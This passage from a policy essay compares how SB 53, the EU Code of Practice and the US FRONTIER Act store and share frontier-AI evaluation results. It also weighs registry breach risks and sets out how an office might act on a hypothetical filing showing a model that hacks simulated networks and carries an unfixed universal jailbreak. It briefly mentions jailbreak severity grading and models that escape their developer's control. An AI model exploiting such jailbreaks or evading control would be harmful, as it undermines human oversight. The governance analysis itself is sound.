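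The EU's Code reverses this arrangement by showing nearly everything to the AI Office and little to the public. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) places these filings under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code's transparency chapter requires developers to keep their more routine documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

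| | SB 53 | EU Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience for results on a new model | Public | AI Office | Public |
| Full version | Developer keeps it for five years | AI Office receives it, subject to national security law | Developer keeps it for five years and sends the office a copy |
| Reason for each redaction | Required in the published document | No general duty to publish | Required in the published document |
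| Freedom-of-information requests | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt | Article 78 and the EU's general exceptions protect filings | Only material from licensed verification is expressly exempt |

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, combines publication, stated reasons and a full copy, which is the best approach of the three on paper. But it gives the full copy little protection. Its freedom-of-information exemption covers only material filed under section 5, on verifiers, while evaluation results are filed under section 4. It limits access to incident and catastrophic-risk reports to officials with a "specific need to know", but does not apply that limit to the full copies of redacted transparency reports.

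The Under Secretary could fix the access rule by regulation. The copies would depend on general exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for confidential commercial information, and a court might decide that some dangerous detail isn't commercial. The bill's exemption for verifiers' material may also be open to challenge, because federal law has required new exemptions of this kind since 2009 to cite a particular paragraph of the Act, and the bill cites only the section. Congress could solve both problems with a one-sentence amendment.

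The bill also limits redactions more strictly in verifiers' reports than in developers' transparency reports. Redactions to a verifier's report must be "reasonably necessary" to protect a listed interest, and the Under Secretary must review a disputed redaction within 30 days if a federal or state attorney general asks. Neither rule applies to transparency reports. Developers can also redact those reports to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California's law doesn't include and that a company could stretch to cover most of a safeguard evaluation.

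State attorneys general who opt in would receive their own copies of some filings. The federal exemption does not bind the states, so a journalist could request the filings from the state with the weakest secrecy law. The Under Secretary should send copies only to states that protect them as well as the federal exemption does.

### The case against a central store

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the federal government's staff records, disclosed that intruders had stolen information on 22.1 million people. Much of it came from background checks for security clearances, in which applicants list their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The intruders had used a contractor's login and stayed in the network for almost a year. The government had a good reason to hold each file, but together they were a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

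A registry would be much smaller, but a breach could be more dangerous. A thief could learn which model is best at each harmful task, which has the weakest safeguards and what rivals will release next. Attackers may also have better tools than they had in 2015, because AI models can now take over hardened test networks cheaply.

Suppose six developers and the office each have a 2% chance of a serious theft in any year. Without a registry, thieves would steal an average of 0.12 developers' results a year. The office's copies would add another 2% × 6 = 0.12, because one theft there would expose all six developers' results at once. This would double the expected loss, since the developers would still have the originals.

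The simplest way to keep the registry secure is to store less in it. McKernon and colleagues want a registry that is "pragmatically confidential and secure", and their principle of collecting only what the office needs is probably its best protection. The office could keep only the digital fingerprints of logs, and the developer would keep the logs themselves and be legally required to preserve them.

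The office could also split its material among separate systems. If it used three, each with an independent 2% risk of loss in a year, the chance of losing all three in that year would fall to about 1 in 125,000. But the chance of losing at least one would rise to almost 6%, so splitting helps only if each part is of little use alone. For example, one system could hold successful attacks under code numbers and another the list that matches the numbers to models, provided that no single contractor's login opens both.

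Officials could also inspect the most sensitive results at the developer's site. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require auditors to do this. Inspecting on site keeps dangerous material in one place, but the developer's site may be no more secure than the government's. Officials would find it harder to compare two companies' logs, and the developer would see which files interested them.

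The best arrangement is probably for the office to hold scores, methods and conclusions, while the developer keeps logs, jailbreaks and answers to biology questions. The office would need a right to see the material the developer keeps within a day, because an official may have to warn other developers about an attack before it spreads.

### Sharing with developers and outside experts

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a wider circle of readers than most registry designs. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind at the time, and Hadfield is also a co-author. They sort safety information into three categories:

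| Category | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, architecture, data, applications | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Evaluation and red-teaming results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, alignment methods, security standards, customer screening | Government, other developers and independent experts |

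The proposal would let a developer that discovers a new danger warn others about to build something similar. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which would give them a reason to join. Experts would receive comparable safety information and advise the government on what to request. These experts would need strong information security, knowledge of a relevant risk and a talent for spotting how people might exploit a system.

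To protect a company's reputation, other developers and experts could receive its reports without its name, while trusted officials would see the name. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may guess the name from the evaluations. Readers often will, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A developer could also give details of a dangerous capability to only some agencies. For example, a cybersecurity agency might be a better recipient for hacking results than a general registry office.

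The categories reflect how commercially sensitive a result is more than how dangerous it is. In the appendix on biology, results on a model's general scientific abilities go only to the government, but evidence that it can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen also goes to rivals and outside experts. Rivals need to know that a model has reached this level, but they rarely need the transcript that proves it. The office should therefore share the finding widely and restrict the transcript to named specialists.

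The categories also overlap. An alignment technique, for example, may both reduce risk and improve the product, so a developer could call it a trade secret while a rival called it safety information. Kolt and colleagues don't define the boundary between the two. The office would have to settle disputes. It could first share what the technique prevents, then decide whether to share how it works.

The proposal would have governments hold more information than McKernon and colleagues would. Its cybersecurity appendix lists, as part of this information, the physical locations of data centres and known flaws in a developer's software, which would be very useful to a saboteur. An office that reads evaluation results does not need these details, though an agency that protects critical infrastructure may.

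### Sharing between governments

A developer that sells worldwide would prefer to write one report. Much of it could be the same everywhere, because the version tested, the method and the score do not depend on the reader's country. METR (2025) drafted a sample safety framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, but warns that the text may not fully comply with either. Evaluation reports could realistically have a common core and a short annex for each country.

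Governments also need a legal basis for accepting a filing made elsewhere. SB 53 provides a limited one for incident reports by letting developers follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's own rules. But that standard need not make developers send reports to California. A developer can therefore satisfy both governments with a filing that only one of them receives, so an agreement between countries should cover access to filings as well as recognition of them.

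Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed agreements guaranteeing adequate protection. Such an agreement should also stop the receiving government from passing on a report or using it to fine the developer without the consent of the government that shared it.

Several obstacles would remain:

- A government that classifies a finding as a national security secret may be unable to share it even with an ally.
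- Developers may fear that a foreign government will pass their methods to its own companies.
- Countries ask different questions, as the Chinese and European rules show.
- The recipient with the weakest security or secrecy law determines how safe a shared report is.

The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 was easier to arrange because the model's weights are public, so the test did not depend on a developer's confidential filing. For closed models, governments could start by exchanging lists of the reports they hold, then request individual results when they need them for a decision. They should share urgent warnings immediately, without the underlying logs.

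### How much to publish

The best argument for publication is that outsiders find mistakes and omissions that officials miss. For example, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked a comparison with human experts, and Reed and colleagues could supply one only because the report was public. A registry office with a few biologists cannot match the number of specialists who might read a published report. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* adds that openness can increase public trust and help companies learn from one another's safety practices.

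Critics reply that attackers can read the reports too, and that developers will write cautiously if their reports may be used in lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. That protection should cover reporting a danger but not failing to deal with it, since a developer could otherwise escape responsibility just by reporting it.

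These objections justify withholding details, but they are weak reasons to withhold scores. Leading developers already publish many scores in their system cards, so an attacker would learn little more from the scores in a registry. A sensible default is to publish everything in the table's public rows and require a reason for any exception.

Governments can also keep too much secret about their own work. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Some passages may deserve secrecy, but if the public cannot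 see any of the rules, it cannot judge whether officials apply them fairly.

The government had to give Protect Democracy an index that described each record and the legal ground for withholding it. A registry office could publish such an index routinely, without waiting for a lawsuit. For the virology report, one line might read, "3,000 model answers, held by the developer, withheld as dangerous technical detail, next review March 2028." An outside virologist could then ask the office to let a vetted colleague examine the answers.

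## Acting on the results

Once a filing is in secure storage, the registry office must decide whether to act on it, often within days. In a hypothetical case, a developer files a report on 1 March for a model it plans to release on 22 March. With its safeguards off, the model took over the office's hardest simulated company network in nine out of ten runs. The developer's previous model never succeeded. Red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in five hours, and the developer is still working on a fix.

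### From filing to decision

On the first day, an official checks that the report is complete. If the report is machine-readable, software can find most gaps, such as a missing model version or a result without its test setup. The official requests any missing information but keeps reading in the meantime, so that a developer can't delay the review by leaving a field blank.

The next step is to decide which filings to act on first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that could be adapted for this. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). An office could grade whole filings in the same way, and also by the time left before release. It should not combine the grades into one total, because a hard-to-use jailbreak that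 unlocks help with a biological weapon would then look moderate. The filing of 1 March should be handled first because it is worrying on every count.

By 3 March the office should have sent the developer a short list of questions:

- Is the tested version the one that will go on sale?
- How long did each successful attack take, and what did it cost?
- Did the model find flaws in real software, and has the developer told the software's makers?
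- Who will get access on 22 March, and will the fix for the jailbreak be ready?

The office should refer the case to the national cyber agency the same day, without waiting for answers. A positive result is fairly strong evidence even from a weak test, as the earlier calculation showed, and a mistaken warning means only a few days' work for the agency. The referral needs to include the ability, the strength of the evidence and the release date, but not the jailbreak or the logs. A worrying biology result would go to the health or biosecurity agency instead. Each agency should name a contact in advance and promise to reply within two days.

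A re-test could take up the following week. The AI Security Institute needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, though it had already built the network. In this case the model's hacking ability is hardly in doubt, so the testers should spend most of their time attacking the repaired safeguards. A decision by 12 March would leave the developer ten days to respond.

### Five possible responses

The mildest response is to record the result and do nothing else. This is right for most filings, and it gives officials a baseline for judging the next model.

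A warning lets the cyber agency tell hospitals, banks and power companies to fix known weaknesses sooner, without naming the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI may briefly favour those who protect systems, and calls for giving them advanced models. OpenAI would profit from that, but giving security teams early access makes sense after a warning too.

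The next option is for the office to require safeguards, letting the release go ahead on 22 March only if the jailbreak no longer works and the developer checks the identity of customers who want the hacking features.

Delaying a model's release helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Suppose that organisations, once warned, fix 15% of their remaining weak systems each week. They would have fixed about 39% after three weeks, when the model is due for release. A four-week delay would raise this to 68%, and another four weeks to 83%. The second four weeks would therefore add about half as much as the first, and even less if a rival is about to release an equally capable model.

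A block has no fixed end, so officials should reserve it for models that no available safeguard can make acceptable. They should be more willing to use one when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

### What each regime would allow

The developer in the example chose to file early. The table shows what the law would have required and the most the office could do.

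| Regime | Would the hacking results be due by 1 March? | Strongest step before 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No, though a quarterly summary of internal risks might mention them | Ask questions; neither office can hold up a release |
| US federal government today | No | Test the model, if the developer agrees |
| Britain | No | Test the model, if the developer agrees |
| EU | No, the Model Report is due at release | Demand information, test the model or restrict it, though the developer might dispute these powers before release |
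| China | No, the application is due before launch but needs no hacking test | Refuse to let the service open |
| South Korea | Depends on the ministerial notice | Order corrections, with a small fine for refusal |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No, though a quarterly summary or a verifier's report might mention them | Suspend or restrict the model by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Only an evaluator's warning, if the risk is imminent | Ask a federal court to block the model |
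| Senate negotiators' draft | Possibly, if the commerce secretary asked for proof of precautions | Block the model |

Britain has some of the best government AI testers but no power to act on what they find. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten critical gaps.

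According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That power would suit this case well, because the secretary could ask for evidence that the jailbreak no longer worked without first having to show that a catastrophe was near.

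The FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedure would be too slow to stop the release. If a licensed verifier sent a supplemental report on 1 March, the developer would have seven days to reply, and the verifier another seven to judge the reply. The developer's response would reach the Under Secretary by 22 March, the day of release. Nothing in the procedure would postpone the release, so the government would need an emergency order to stop it.

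### Emergency orders or a court's approval

The FRONTIER Act and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 both give private evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. They differ on who may then stop the model.

Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement that a model presents such a risk. The order could cover development, release or internal use. It could also be narrow, for example allowing access for security teams but not the public. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait.

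If the Secretary served the order on 12 March, the developer would have until 22 March to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. The order would lapse by 26 April unless the Secretary had made a full written finding and issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

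Until a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order. After that, a federal court in Washington could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only after presenting its own case to a federal court and winning an order. The risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

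*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main criticisms of the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override many state laws but would not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

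Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the company would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

The argument for involving a judge is stronger than these criticisms suggest, because an official who can halt a model without a court's approval could use the power to punish a company for political reasons. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes how Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute on 26 March. Anthropic itself supported a government power to block models in an earlier framework, which The Next Web covered in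 *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

But a court's approval could come too late. In the example, the government would have ten days to prepare a detailed technical case and persuade a judge. A better law would let the Secretary halt the model at once but require confirmation within two weeks by a judge, who would weigh the harm of a halt against the harm of a release. This would keep the speed of the House bill without leaving a developer with almost no access to a court for up to 45 days.

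Both bills would still be hard to apply to this case, because a jump in a test score does not prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The unfixed jailbreak and the release date make the argument for an order much stronger. If the developer fixed the jailbreak by 15 March, which would be the best outcome, the government would probably have no grounds for an order.

### A common hazard scale

Neither bill specifies in advance which test result would lead to which response. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would do so with a common hazard scale. The document names no author, so its political support is hard to judge.

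NIST would set the levels with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Each level would require its own safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the level.

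In the example, the developer would have known before 1 March that taking over the hardest network put its model on a higher level. If that level required safeguards to withstand 400 hours of expert attack, safeguards jailbroken in five hours would clearly fail, and nobody would need to argue about whether a catastrophe was imminent.

The comparison with nuclear material has limits, because inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, while a model's level would depend on the test and on how hard the testers tried. The agencies would also have to revise the levels often, as the rapid progress on Britain's simulated networks shows. And the proposal leaves open who could stop a release if an examiner found the safeguards too weak. Still, the proposal is the most useful of the recent ideas for a registry office, because a filed result would create a specific duty.

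*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix on how to grade AI safety risks.

### Whether the office could do the work

The FRONTIER Act creates its central office in one line of its definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The bill authorises no budget or special hiring powers, and the Under Secretary may collect fees only to cover the cost of handling disclosure statements. An earlier draft gave most of the work to CAISI's director, authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical experts. Critics reasonably fear that the new version would create an office too weak for its duties.

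The first deadlines would be tight. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations, each after public notice and comment, and open two confidential reporting channels. If the appointment took 60 days and public comment another 60, only 60 days would remain for everything else.

The routine workload is more manageable. Suppose 60 filings arrive in a year and each takes a day to read. Twenty of them also need a 15-day full review, and six need a ten-day re-test by a team of five. That adds up to 660 working days, or about three full-time staff. But two re-tests may fall in the same fortnight, and a biologist cannot stand in for a hacking expert, so a realistic minimum might be 20 specialists. At $300,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year, plus the cost of a secure laboratory. Congress could easily afford this, though recruitment would be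 as hard as it is for resident examiners.

A staff shortage also affects how a review deadline works. The House bill has no review period, so a developer could publish its report at the moment of release. A 30-day wait would help, but if the office could re-test two models a month and five arrived, three would be released without a re-test when the deadline passed. Without a deadline, the staff shortage would keep those three off the market indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to let the office extend the period once, by two weeks, with written reasons and only for models that scored high on the screening test for dangerous abilities.

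### Objections to the requirement as a whole

Some critics worry that filings create false assurance, because a customer who finds a model on the office's public search page may assume that the government has approved it. This risk is greatest where the office is too small to do much testing. The search page should therefore show whether officials have tested the model themselves, and a receipt for a filing should confirm only that the office received it.

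Others see the requirement as disguised licensing. In *RTFB*, thezvi quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called an earlier AI bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A duty to file is much milder, but the objection is stronger when officials can extend a review or halt a release. Supporters should admit that these powers are a limited form of licensing and defend them for the few models that need them.

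The burden on smaller firms depends mostly on the threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempts startups and smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. For a developer that spends tens of millions on training, the 24 working days estimated earlier for a first report are a minor burden. They could be a significant one for a small team that cheaply adapts someone else's model, which is a good reason to start with a short notice and a screening test. Conflicting rules may cost companies more than the filings do. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a regulatory patchwork is costly and confusing, and wants one federal law that overrides state rules. A common format would remove some of that cost even if state laws stayed in force.

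A related complaint is that large companies welcome rules their rivals can't afford. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in 2025. OpenAI has since asked Congress for compulsory alignment tests before release, and Stanciuc (2026) remarks in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The complaint is a serious objection to compulsory verifiers and tests that only a large safety team can run. It is a weaker objection to filing, especially if the office builds the required tests and lets every developer use them for free.

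The most convincing objection is that governments will collect evidence and never use it. Nobody outside the AI Office knows what it has done with the Model Reports it has received, and California need not report on the summaries of internal risk it receives. An office can answer this objection only by keeping a record of its work. Every quarter, it should publish how many filings it received, how long the first reading took, and how many filings led to questions, referrals, re-tests or changes in a release. If no official has used an item in two years, the office should stop asking for it, unless it covers a rare but severe danger.
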